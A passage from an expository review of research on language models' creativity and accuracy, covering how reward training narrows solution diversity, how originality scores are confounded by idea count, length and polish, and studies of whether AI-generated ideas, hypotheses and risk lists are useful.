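Developers also train models for accuracy by rewarding right answers. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) explains why this can leave a model with fewer ways to solve a problem correctly. The paper studies worked solutions, where "correct" means that the solution succeeds, which is related to factual accuracy but not the same.

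A method called STaR has the model write many solutions, keeps the correct ones, trains the model on them and repeats. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and fails the other 50%. In Luyten and van der Schaar's equation for STaR, the logarithm of the ratio between A and B grows at the rate

(*p*_A − *p*_B) / (*p*_A + *p*_B)

which is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, at the start. By the time A has 64% and B has 16%, the rate is 0.6. The commoner method turns up more often among the correct samples, so training strengthens it more, and it turns up more often still. B fades although it is just as correct.

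An idealised version of GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, has the same effect. DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, instead moves the ratio between the probabilities of correct solutions back towards its value in a reference model.

Developers often add a bonus for entropy or a penalty for straying from the original model. Both can slow the narrowing, but neither depends on what the solutions contain. Luyten and van der Schaar add a penalty that does:

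*Q* = Σ *k*(*a*, *b*) *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*), summed over all pairs of correct solutions

where *k* is the similarity of solutions *a* and *b*. Suppose a model splits its answers equally between method A and a reworded copy of A, with a similarity of 0.9. Then *Q* is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.95. If it splits them between A and a truly different method with a similarity of 0.1, *Q* is 0.55. The entropy is the same in both cases, so only *Q* favours the second method over the rewording. Wrong solutions do not enter the sum, so the model gains nothing by finding new ways to fail.

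Some trade-off remains even here, because pushing too hard for variety produces more errors. In the equation for the end point of training, a wrong solution is about e^(−(1 − *c*)/*ε*) times as likely as a correct one, where *c* is the similarity penalty on the correct solution and *ε* is the weight on entropy. With *ε* at 0.2, that is 0.7% with no penalty and 8% with a penalty of 0.5. The analysis also assumes that training can set each solution's probability separately, but a real network uses the same weights to produce all its solutions.

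Correctness does not require the narrowing. In the example, a model could stop failing and still use A 60% of the time and B 40%, the same proportions as before. *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, presented in 2026, makes this the explicit goal of training. The paper attributes the loss of variety to reinforcement learning's implicit objective, which concentrates on the most likely solutions and neglects the rest. Its method has a setting for balancing precision and diversity, which a developer needs whenever a model cannot match the ideal proportions exactly.

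Some experimental evidence suggests that a model can give more varied correct answers without becoming less accurate. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) used an LLM judge to group a model's solutions by strategy and gave correct solutions from small groups a larger reward. On mathematics, physics and medical problems, the model became more likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, and no less likely to succeed on a single attempt.

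Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PowerFlow*, treat the balance between accuracy and divergent thinking as a single adjustable setting. They train a model to match the base model's probabilities after raising them to a power and rescaling them, with a correction for length. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A power of 2 sharpens them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, which suits reasoning, where the most likely answer is often right. A power of 0.5 flattens them to about 47%, 33% and 19%, which suits creative work. The same base model can therefore produce a version for each use. Flattening spreads probability over answers the base model could already produce, so it adds breadth without necessarily making the best idea more original.

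### One dimension or two

The evidence favours treating factual accuracy and divergent thinking as two partly overlapping dimensions rather than opposite ends of one scale. CoVe made most of the models tested more factual without making them less inventive, and rewarding rare solutions widened the range of correct answers without lowering accuracy. However, the small models that Glazer and colleagues steered did trade one for the other.

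Inside those models, the cosine between the creativity direction and the direction from correct to incorrect answers is 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. Squaring the cosines gives a rough measure of the overlap, 0.55 and 0.48, so about half of one direction lies along the other. The control was a direction for positive and negative sentiment, which should be unrelated to creativity. It was not entirely clean, with a cosine of −0.07 with Llama's creativity direction but −0.46 with Qwen's. Glazer and colleagues did not try steering along the half of the creativity direction that is independent of errors, which would directly test whether a developer can increase creativity without increasing errors.

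In the Chatbot Arena writing ratings, models that know more also tend to write better. Better training evidently improves both abilities, and the trade-off appears when someone adjusts a finished model to favor one over the other. A high accuracy score is therefore no reason to expect dull ideas from a model, and its false statements should still count against it when its ideas are lively.

The two scores have to come from the same model with the same settings. In the steering experiment, Qwen reached its best accuracy (50.0%) and its best surprise score (0.083) at opposite ends of the steering range. A developer who published those two figures side by side would be describing performance that no single setting achieves.

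## Number of ideas, length and polish mistaken for originality

A model's originality score can rise without its ideas becoming more original, because scorers can mistake the number of answers, their detail or their polish for originality. Domanti and colleagues quote an answer from an experiment by Vikram Arora and colleagues, in which a chatbot had to find uses for a shoe. It proposed a portable Zen garden, explained how to make one from fine sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake, and promised instant relaxation for "the foot-weary soul". The Zen garden is the idea, the instructions are elaboration, and the slogan is polish. Chatbots also tend to give far more answers than people do.

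### More ideas

Psychologists call the link between originality scores and the number of ideas the fluency confound. It is strongest when researchers add up the scores of all the ideas on a list. For example, one rarity formula gives each idea a score of 1 − *m*/*N*, where *m* of *N* people give that idea. Someone who writes five ideas that only 2% of people give scores 5 × 0.98, or 4.9. Someone who writes twenty ideas that 30% of people give scores 20 × 0.70, or 14. According to *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests*, Runco and colleagues called this kind of total "weighted fluency".

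Giving points only for rare ideas weakens the link between the number of ideas and the originality score but doesn't remove it. *Scoring Originality in Mathematical Problem-Solving* gives the example of two students who produce only rare solutions, where the one who produces more of them still gets the higher total.

Total scores are especially misleading for chatbots. In Domanti's data, ChatGPT-4o gave an average of 43.8 ideas per session across the shoe and fork tasks, while students gave 15.6. Human raters gave the more creative students a slightly higher average mark per idea than ChatGPT-4o, but multiplying each average mark by the number of ideas gives a total of about 87 for a ChatGPT-4o session and 33 for a more creative student who gave 15.6 ideas.

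Scoring only the best idea still favors long lists, because a longer list has more chances to include a highly rated idea by luck. Suppose the ratings of someone's ideas follow a bell curve and each idea is an independent draw. If Φ(*x*) is the chance that one idea falls below *x*, the chance that all *n* ideas do is Φ(*x*)^*n*. The chance that no idea is more than one standard deviation above the average is therefore 42% for five ideas and 0.1% for forty. The table shows the expected results for the same ability, in standard deviations above the average idea.

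| Ideas on the list | Best idea | Average of the best three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.47 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 1.81 |

Scoring a list by the average of its best three ideas instead of its single best increases the advantage of long lists. The gap between a list of five ideas and a list of forty is 1.0 standard deviations for the best idea and about 1.3 for the average of the best three, because the third-best idea in a list of five is only the middle one.

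Real lists gain less than this from extra ideas, because ideas from one source resemble each other and some sources rarely produce a top idea. Domanti's raters gave high marks to fewer ideas from ChatGPT-4o than from the students, although ChatGPT-4o produced nearly three times as many.

### Average, best few or a fixed number

Suppose Anna's five ideas get ratings of 4, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Ben has the same five and adds five more, rated 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1.

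| Score | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 13 | 22 |
| Average | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Average of the best three | 3.0 | 3.3 |

Ben has everything Anna has and one more good idea, so an average that ranks Anna higher is hard to defend as a measure of what each can come up with. The total, however, gives Ben six points for two weak ideas and two dull ones. Scoring only the best three ideas comes closest to common sense here, but it favours long lists.

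Saretzki, Andrae and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of response aggregation methods in divergent thinking assessments*, compared methods of turning a person's ideas into one score, using 300 people recruited online. They checked how well each score correlated with the participants' real-life creative behaviour, belief in their own creativity, and the personality trait of openness. The methods that did best were max-scoring with the three highest-rated ideas and snapshot scoring, in which a rater gives one mark to the whole list. Scores that used fewer than three ideas were not reliable enough.

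That is good evidence for tests of people, but a researcher comparing a student's list with a chatbot's list of forty ideas needs to equalise their lengths before taking the best three from each. The cleanest way is to ask both for the same number of ideas. If the data already exist, the researcher can draw ten ideas at random from the longer list, repeat the draw many times and average the results. Sampling discards information about fluency, which is a legitimate part of divergent thinking, so the researcher should report the number of ideas as a separate score.

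A user who is willing to read forty ideas benefits from the best of them, if they can recognise it. Comparing models that produce different numbers of ideas is relevant for that user, but it measures productivity rather than originality.

### More detail per idea

Matching the number of ideas does not control for their length. Hubert and colleagues matched the number of ideas from GPT-4 and from people and still found GPT-4 more original, but its answers were also several times as long.

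Elaboration bias is a scorer's tendency to rate longer, more detailed answers as more original. The term comes from Min Tang and colleagues, whose experiment Dolan (2025) describes in *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*. In it, 202 students in Germany worked in pairs, with Google, or with ChatGPT. The tasks included finding uses for pants and a fork and imagining a world without food. Human judges rated the pairs' ideas most original on all three divergent tasks. But OCSAI, the scorer trained on human ratings, put the ChatGPT users ahead of the pairs.

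Tang's team then controlled for length in characters. Dolan reports that ChatGPT's advantage disappeared, while Domanti and colleagues write that it shrank significantly. Controlling for length means estimating how many points each extra character adds, then comparing answers as if they were equally long. This works well when the lengths overlap, with some people writing long answers and some chatbots short ones. If people typically write three words and the chatbot fifteen, hardly any answers are similar in length and the correction is largely extrapolation.

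Arora and colleagues avoided the extrapolation by cutting each machine answer down to its core idea, such as "Portable Zen Garden". OCSAI still rated the core ideas of ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 as more original than students' answers. This conflicts with the simplest reading of Tang's result, which is that length explains the whole advantage.

### Cutting answers to the core idea

Domanti and colleagues also reduced answers to their core ideas, but used more scorers. Their 4,813 answers came from 81 Italian psychology students, who were recorded speaking their ideas aloud for three minutes per object, and from 81 separate ChatGPT-4o chats with the same instructions. Two trained students rated the full answers. OCSAI, CLAUS (the multilingual scorer trained on human ratings) and ChatGPT-4o rated the full answers and then the core ideas. ChatGPT-4o received the same rating instructions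 as the students. All scores below are on a 1 to 5 scale.

| Scorer | Text | ChatGPT-4o's ideas | More creative students | Less creative students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | full answer | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| OCSAI | full answer | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| OCSAI | core idea | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| CLAUS | full answer | 3.31 | 3.09 | 2.96 |
| CLAUS | core idea | 3.02 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| ChatGPT-4o | full answer | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 |
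| ChatGPT-4o | core idea | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.04 |

All three machine scorers ranked ChatGPT-4o first on the full answers, whereas people ranked the more creative students first. On the core ideas alone, all three machine scorers put the more creative students first, although their lead with OCSAI was tiny and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). When ChatGPT-4o rated the core ideas instead of the full answers, its scores fell by 1.43 points for its own ideas but only about 0.3 for the students' ideas, so more than a point of the drop for its own ideas came from detail that the students had never supplied.

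The reversal is partly due to how the team divided the students. They split them separately for each scorer, so OCSAI's "more creative" half contains the students OCSAI rated highest. Some of them are there by luck, which makes that half look better in any comparison that uses the same scores. Averaging the two halves gives a rough figure for all the students. On that basis, ChatGPT-4o's lead shrank from about 0.21 to 0.14 with OCSAI and disappeared with CLAUS. With ChatGPT-4o as judge, a lead of 0.77 became a deficit of 0.35.

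This partly reconciles the study with Arora's, which used only OCSAI and compared the models with students as a single group. In both studies, OCSAI rated the models' core ideas above the average student's. How much of a chatbot's lead is due to length evidently depends on the scorer, and length seems to affect OCSAI the least of the three scorers, at least on these two objects.

The study is also limited by having only two human raters, who gave nearly every answer the same mark, so the human ranking depends on the few answers they marked differently. They did not rate the core ideas, so it is impossible to tell whether the machine scorers' new ranking agrees with people's because the cut removed a bias or because it removed something people would also have valued. The students' answers were spoken and ChatGPT-4o's were written, which probably widened the difference in length.

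Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban, in *AI is Misled by GenAI*, reworded answers from seven models to make them less wordy while keeping the ideas. They scored both versions with OCSAI, CLAUS and two semantic-distance tools, and compared them with answers from 30 people. The models' median lead in originality fell from 1.46 standard deviations to 0.80, so nearly half of the lead came from the wording. People's answers were more varied than the models', and the rewording narrowed that gap from 0.85 to 0.57. Thirty people is a small sample, and all the scorers were automatic.

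### Whether the detail is part of the idea

Shortening an answer can remove the idea itself. One student in Domanti's more creative group suggested using a fork as a bridge in an anthill, with ants crossing from one side to the other. Shortening this to "bridge" removes the ants, which make it funny and unusual. Someone has to judge how much of an answer is its core, and that judgement can change the score.

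To test whether a detail adds originality, a scorer can remove it and check whether the idea changes. Without the ants, the fork is only a vague sort of bridge, so the ants count toward originality. Without the toothpick rake, the shoe is still a Zen garden, although a reader knows less about how to make it. The rake belongs in a separate score for elaboration or appropriateness, because it helps to show that the idea could work. Removing the slogan about the foot-weary soul changes nothing, so it can be ignored.

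Shortening answers before scoring them loses more when the answers are plans than when they are uses for a shoe. If a model warns a town that its replacement ferry may fail because ice closes the landing before it closes the river, shortening the warning to "ferry failure" removes the detail the town needs to know what to prepare. An evaluator who trims every answer to three words will make thoughtful answers look glib.

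Another option is to lengthen the short answers. A researcher could write a three-word and a fifteen-word version of every idea, whether it came from a student or a chatbot, and have people and machines score them all. If the long versions score higher for students and chatbots alike, the scorer has an elaboration bias. If the chatbot's ideas still score higher at both lengths, its lead comes from something other than length. Urban's rewording covers only half of this design, because it shortens the chatbot's answers and leaves the students' answers unchanged.

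### Polish and self-preference

Automatic graders rewarded form over content long before chatbots. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2002 study in which an early essay-grading program gave high marks to essays with little content but the right formal features. It also cites a 2025 finding that graders built on language models tend to rate machine-written essays above human ones.

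Strictly, self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to favour its own output over equally good work by others. Domanti and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any automatic scorer that prefers machine-written answers to human ones. The difference matters because replacing the judge with another company's model would remove strict self-preference but not a general preference for machine-written prose.

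The data show little sign that ChatGPT-4o favoured its own ideas as a judge. CLAUS runs on XLM-RoBERTa, which wrote none of the answers, yet it also ranked ChatGPT-4o's full answers first. In standard deviations of each scorer's marks, ChatGPT-4o's lead over the more creative students was about 0.7 with CLAUS, 0.5 with ChatGPT-4o as judge and 0.3 with OCSAI. When the answers were reduced to their core ideas, ChatGPT-4o rated its own no higher than those of the less creative students, though a judge that favoured its own ideas should still have rated them higher.

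However, the cut can't separate length from polish, because it removes the slogan along with the sand and the rake. Separating them would require two versions of the same length, one plain and one polished.

Detecting strict self-preference requires at least two models that judge each other's answers as well as their own. Suppose models A and B each write uses for a fork. A gives its own answers 3.4 on average and B's answers 3.0. B gives A's answers 3.3 and its own 3.1. Both judges prefer A's answers, which may be better or just longer. But A's lead is 0.4 when A judges and 0.2 when B judges. Since both judges score the same answers, the 0.2 difference suggests self-preference in one or both of them, unless they differ in how strongly they respond to length. Repeating the comparison on core ideas would check for that.

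### Scoring the rarity of claims

Essays are a harder case than uses for a shoe, because polish makes up more of what a reader sees. Inoshita and colleagues try to remove it by scoring only what an essay asserts. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini extracts each essay's claims, reasons, evidence, counterarguments and rebuttals.
2. A program converts each claim into an embedding.
3. It finds the five most similar claims in the collection of essays and averages their similarity.
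4. The claim's rarity is one minus that average, and the essay's score is the average over its claims.

If a claim's five nearest neighbours have similarities of 0.9, 0.85, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.8, the average is 0.84 and the rarity is 0.16. The program scores the rarity of the evidence in the same way.

One study measured how rare the claims and evidence were in 1,375 essays by school students and 1,000 by AI models, about car-free cities and the US Electoral College. Claim rarity averaged 0.170 for the students and 0.037 for the models, and evidence rarity 0.092 for the students and 0.048 for the models. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' essays 0.998 out of 1 for logic and the students' 0.609. One student essay that scored high for rarity starts its sentences in lower case, but it discusses stress, exercise and how to get to work in the rain. An essay that scored low for rarity has perfect marks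 for logic and repeats that fewer cars would help the environment.

The method separates claims from prose, and the difference in claims is large. But a model that writes hundreds of essays on the same question from the same source material will add many near-copies of its own claims to the collection, and each copy makes the others look common. The figure of 0.037 therefore probably reflects both the narrow range of the models' essays and how ordinary each essay is.

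Inoshita and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.67 between quality and claim rarity, which they interpret as a trade-off between writing well and being original. The evidence for this is weak, because the calculation combines students, who had low quality marks and rare claims, with models, which had high marks and common claims. The two groups' averages and spreads imply a correlation of about −0.64 even if quality and rarity were unrelated within each group. The result therefore doesn't suggest that a student who argues more carefully makes more common claims.

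The combined score is worse. It averages four standardised components (the rarity of the claims, of the evidence and of the essay's structure, and the depth of the reasoning) and multiplies the result by quality. Students scored −0.015 and models −0.001. But the two example essays in the paper fit the formula only if the team standardised the students' essays separately from the models'. That sets each group's average on every component to zero, so the two groups were bound to get nearly the same score however original either was.

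Multiplying by quality also rewards low quality in weak essays. A below-average total is negative, so a low quality mark moves it up towards zero. An essay with a total of −1.2 stays at −1.2 if its logic is perfect, but rises to −0.6 if its logic gets half marks.

Users of the method should therefore treat claim rarity and quality separately. Claim-rarity scores also depend on which model extracts the claims. When Inoshita and colleagues repeated the extraction with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, scores from different models correlated at only 0.48 on average. They have not compared the scores with experts' judgements of originality, and the models that wrote the essays, such as PaLM 2 and GPT-4, are old.

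### Brainstorming with a person or with a chatbot

Number, length and variety did not vary together in an experiment at Penn State University. The researchers randomly assigned people to work with another person (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o (72 people). Participants did the Alternative Uses Test and wrote short stories, with partners taking turns to go first. According to the study's preprint, *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

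McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, reports the main figures from an interview with two of the researchers. Human pairs came up with about 10 uses per object, and people working with GPT-4o came up with about 12. GPT-4o's ideas averaged about 13 words, compared with three for people's. The groups with GPT-4o seemed more original at first, but their lead disappeared once the researchers accounted for length.

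The human pairs' ideas were also more different from one another, and the difference grew as the work went on. Across the study, people who had worked with GPT-4o produced more similar ideas. The two extra uses per object therefore didn't make the ideas more varied.

Even when the researchers looked only at what each person had written, people produced more varied ideas with a human partner than with GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's own repetitive ideas can't fully explain the difference. Clin Lai, one of the researchers, suggests as one possible interpretation that participants may have been less engaged when working with the AI. They may also have followed the chatbot's lead, or tried less hard to be different from a partner whose answers were long and sounded finished.

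The comparison is between working with GPT-4o and working with another person, so it doesn't show whether working with GPT-4o is better than working alone. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might give shorter or more varied suggestions. Tang's students, who used ChatGPT in a different country and on partly different tasks, showed a similar pattern. Human judges preferred the ideas of the human pairs, and the longer answers scored higher only with the automatic scorer.

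## Whether original ideas are useful ones

An idea is useful to a decision-maker if it changes what they do and the change turns out better. Suppose a town is running a ferry while its only bridge is closed, and a model warns that ice can block the landing before the river freezes. The warning is useful if it leads the council to hire a crew to clear the ice and the ferry keeps running in January. If the council had already planned to hire the crew, the warning changed nothing, however original it was. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, 2026) uses a similar standard for business, defining strategy as choosing present actions that create superior future value.

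The council can estimate an idea's value in advance. Suppose there is a 30% chance that ice will close the landing, a closure would cost £200,000, and a crew costing £25,000 would prevent it. The expected loss is £60,000, so hiring the crew saves £35,000 on average. If the chance were only 5%, the expected loss would be £10,000 and the council would be right not to hire the crew. The warning would then be true and new but have no value. Even with a 30% chance, the winter may turn out mild and leave the crew idle, so researchers need to look at many decisions to tell whether a source of ideas is useful.

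An original idea is useful only if it is plausible and relevant to the decision, someone acts on it, and the action helps. If half of the remaining ideas met each of these four conditions in turn, only one in 16 original ideas would bring a benefit. Researchers have measured originality and plausibility many times. For relevance, they mostly rely on ratings by people in the field, such as the workers who rated workplace-risk scenarios for usefulness. Most evidence about action is what people say they would do, and only a few small studies have looked at benefit. Unoriginal ideas can be useful too, for example by reminding a council of an obvious hazard it has forgotten.

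### Ideas from a single keyword

LiveIdeaBench covers originality and plausibility. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context*, gave 41 models one scientific keyword at a time, from a list of 1,180 in 22 fields, and asked for an idea of at most 100 words. The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026, but the models date from early 2025 or before. Each model received five scores from 1 to 10:

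- Originality, feasibility and clarity: three LLM judges, picked at random from a panel of ten, mark each idea. No model judges its own ideas.
- "Fluency": one judge compares a model's ideas for the same keyword. Completely different ideas about different problems earn 10 and identical ideas earn 1.
- "Flexibility": a program averages the other four scores for each keyword and takes the 30th percentile across keywords.

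The names "fluency" and "flexibility" are misleading. Fluency here measures breadth, and flexibility measures how well a model does on its weaker topics. A model that averages 4 on 40% of the keywords and 8 on the rest has a flexibility of 4, although its overall average is 6.4.

The scores correlated at only 0.357 with LiveBench, a benchmark of general capability, so LiveBench accounts for about 13% of the variation between models. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.62, so the true link could be negligible or fairly strong. For example, QwQ-32B-preview ranked eighth of 41 on ideas but fourth from last on LiveBench. However, when a program could not find this model's final idea, the judges marked its whole reasoning instead, so its rank is not strictly comparable with the others. Length alone had little effect on quality, with a correlation of 0.089.

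No model scored highest on both originality and feasibility. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning had the highest originality and moderate feasibility, while Amazon's Nova Pro showed the opposite pattern. DeepSeek-R1 did well on both, so a model can produce ideas that are both original and feasible.

LiveIdeaBench cannot measure relevance, because it gives models only a keyword, with no problem to solve. Its plausibility scores are also uncertain. Ruan and colleagues warn that the judge models may wrongly score ideas outside their knowledge, and they checked the judges against human experts in only one field, partial differential equations.

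### Scientists rating ideas about their own papers

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the largest expert study, consulted people who already had a problem to solve. It started with 121,640 preprints (papers posted before journal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's puzzle, background and hypotheses. Twenty-six other models then proposed their own hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. A program removed papers whose background revealed the original hypotheses.

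Each author saw five of the proposed hypotheses for their own paper. They rated each one from 1 to 9 on how novel and feasible it was, how likely it was to be true and how willing they would be to pursue it. After removing careless responses, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of the 6,749 scientists who took part.

Models without a reasoning step proposed similar hypotheses for the same paper, while reasoning models' hypotheses varied as much as the human authors' did. Reasoning models did worse on screen designs, which suggests that how narrow a model's ideas are depends on the task as well as the model. The hypothesis result relies on embeddings, which do not separate the subject of a hypothesis from the mechanism it proposes.

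Human authors proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, no model did. Giving models the paper's introduction or live web search did not close the gap.

Null hypotheses can be very useful because they stop people from wasting money. If the landing can take only one boat at a time, the hypothesis that a second boat will not shorten the queue saves the council from buying one. The comparison slightly favours the human authors, since they may have had early results when they wrote their hypotheses.

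Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null statement had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release. The rise fits their findings about models, but whether AI caused it cannot be determined from abstracts.

### Whether expert approval is a biased measure

The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses similar to their own, even after the analysis accounted for their probability and novelty ratings. When a hypothesis was 0.1 closer to a scientist's own in embedding similarity, the scientist rated it about 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.32 points lower for novelty.

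Willingness to pursue a hypothesis was also much more strongly associated with its probability than with its novelty. One extra point of probability went with 0.31 more points of willingness, compared with 0.12 for novelty. A hypothesis would need about 2.6 more points of novelty to offset a one-point drop in probability. Senior scientists were slightly less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, although they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable.

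Some of this may be good judgement. The authors' hypotheses came from their finished papers, so they usually knew whether the evidence had supported them. A hypothesis similar to a supported one deserved a higher probability. Scientists also have the equipment and skills for work close to their own. Senior scientists' reluctance is harder to justify by the quality of the hypotheses, but they may have had less time or more projects of their own.

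A preference that suits each scientist can still be bad for the field, because there may be no scientist who would naturally pursue an unfamiliar idea. Expert approval is therefore decent evidence that an idea is plausible and relevant to that expert, but it probably undervalues unfamiliar ideas. Every scientist in the study also knew that a model had written the hypotheses, and saying they would pursue an idea did not commit them to doing so.

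Rating ideas by how interesting they are raises a similar problem. In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2026) had more than 100 research group leaders rate thousands of suggestions from an AI system. A program could predict the ratings better than chance from features of a concept network built from 58 million papers. The leaders' interest thus depended partly on how the concepts already appeared in the literature, and nobody yet knows whether the ideas they found interesting would have worked.

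### Whether LLM judges can replace the experts

Bao and colleagues had three models from 2025 rate the hypotheses using the same instructions as the scientists. The highest correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' on any measure was 0.35. The models rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists marked weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely widened the spread.

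The judges also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 with DeepSeek-R1 and 6.67 to 4.36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scientists rated only the models' hypotheses, so the study cannot show whether they would have agreed with the judges.

A stronger judge model did better on a different test. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, about as closely as the experts' scores correlated with each other (0.57). The smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.43. Agreement was lowest on soundness, both among the experts and between the experts and the models. All the ideas came from systems running on GPT-6 Astra, so the test could not show whether GPT-6 Astra prefers machine-written ideas to human ones.

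Other comparisons fall between these results. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with two annotators about 72% of the time on which of two proposals was more original, with a margin of error of about 11 points over 60 comparisons. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), the best judge identified the better-rated ideas 53.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human reviewers' own consistency was 56.1%. The paper also warns that matching human agreement would not be enough, because a judge can be more consistent than people while relying on irrelevant features.

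Training on experts' preferences improves agreement but also copies their biases. Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' ratings. In 69% of pairs of biology hypotheses it had not seen, the model correctly predicted which one the scientist would find more novel. For comparison, pairs of conference reviewers preferred the same paper 61% of the time, although reviewing a finished paper is a different task. If scientists undervalue unfamiliar ideas, a model that predicts their choices will too.

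### Helping people list the risks of AI

Teams that assess a new AI system often begin by listing what could go wrong. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested whether a language model improves these lists. They ran ten workshops with 54 people. Six teams considered a chatbot companion and four considered a system that helps allocate donor kidneys. Half the teams could ask a tool based on GPT-4.1 for hints, related risks or real incidents, and have it group their notes. Five people with experience in law or AI engineering then rated every entry.

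| Risks listed | Chatbot, with tool | Chatbot, without | Kidneys, with tool | Kidneys, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Plausibility (1 to 5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Novelty (1 to 3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

Teams with the tool listed more risks for the chatbot, and raters found these risks more plausible and more severe but no more novel. For the kidney system, the only significant gain was that the risks were more specific to that use. Fewer than a quarter of all ideas came directly from the tool, and most teams wanted to think of their own ideas first.

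The evidence is limited despite the number of entries. The ten workshops included only one team for each combination of product, brainstorming method and access to the tool, so one unusually talkative team could account for much of any difference between conditions.

In the chatbot workshops, people who had the tool were also more confident about assessing risks (3.80 against 3.03 out of 5) and less anxious (1.77 against 2.47). Although they had listed more risks, they were more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend (2.74 against 1.97). That may be reasonable, since they had also listed more ways to reduce the risks. But confidence is useful only if it is justified, and one participant noticed that people became "less critical of what the tool said" under time pressure. Nobody followed a real decision to see whether the assessment improved it.

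Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, used simulated people to brainstorm the risks of an AI system. A model starts with a few roles, such as developers, users and regulators, and lists who else the system affects from each role's perspective. It then plays all of these roles, passing risks between connected ones. Finally, a program ranks the risks by the network position of the role that raised them. One ranking favours risks from roles that link otherwise separate groups, such as a parent who connects home and school.

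This ranking scored 3.48 out of 5 for novelty, about 1.1 points more than a single model playing an expert. However, a generated risk received a score only if it matched one of 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in earlier workshops and experts had rated. Only 108 of the 244 had a match, and a generated risk that no practitioner had listed received no score. The parent's warning that users may rely too heavily on the chatbot got the top mark for novelty, yet Zhou and colleagues note that earlier research had documented it.

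They also tested whether the lists helped people. Forty young chatbot users in 11 teams repeatedly asked "what happens next?", moving from immediate consequences to more distant ones. Five teams started from risks identified by practitioners and six from the same number of generated risks.

| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | Generated list |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.2 | 5.2 |
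| Second step | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third step | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

Using practitioners' risks for comparison was a good choice, because any list might help more than no list. But the researchers only counted and categorised the new risks, without rating their quality, so the extra five or six per team could be valuable warnings or remote guesses that take up an assessor's time.

### A decision with a known outcome

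*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, an experiment published in *Strategy Science*, tested people on a choice that could be right or wrong. The 348 participants, all with some experience of business decisions, watched pitch videos for two Kickstarter products, listed the pros and cons of each and chose the one they expected to succeed. One product, a water filter bottle, had reached the market, while the other, a charging and storage product, had failed. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes per product.

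| | No time limit, alone | No time limit, with GPT-4o | Time limit, alone | Time limit, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 87 | 85 | 105 | 71 |
| Categories covered | 4.10 | 9.42 | 3.23 | 4.15 |
| Points per category | 2.39 | 1.59 | 2.43 | 1.48 |
| Chose the successful product | 62.1% | 65.9% | 54.3% | 64.8% |

GPT-4o made people's lists much broader but shallower. Without a time limit, the share of points about matters other than customers and marketing, such as costs or competitors, rose from 17% to 42%. Part of this increase came from the experiment's design, because the researchers had instructed GPT-4o to answer using the same ten categories they later counted.

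The better lists did not lead to significantly better choices. Across the two time conditions, 65.4% of people with GPT-4o chose correctly, compared with 57.8% of those without it. The 95% interval for the difference is about −3 to +18 points, so the true effect could be anything from a small loss to a large gain. The experiment also used only one pair of products. If the videos made the deciding factor obvious, extra categories could not have helped, though they might with another pair. The result therefore does not show that longer lists of considerations usually fail to improve decisions.

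The broader lists also had drawbacks. Without a time limit, people who used GPT-4o reported more information overload (2.36 against 1.59) and felt less that the list was their own (4.96 against 5.59). They also remembered slightly fewer of their own points. A council officer with a list of forty hazards could likewise have trouble finding the three that matter.

### Three ways to measure usefulness

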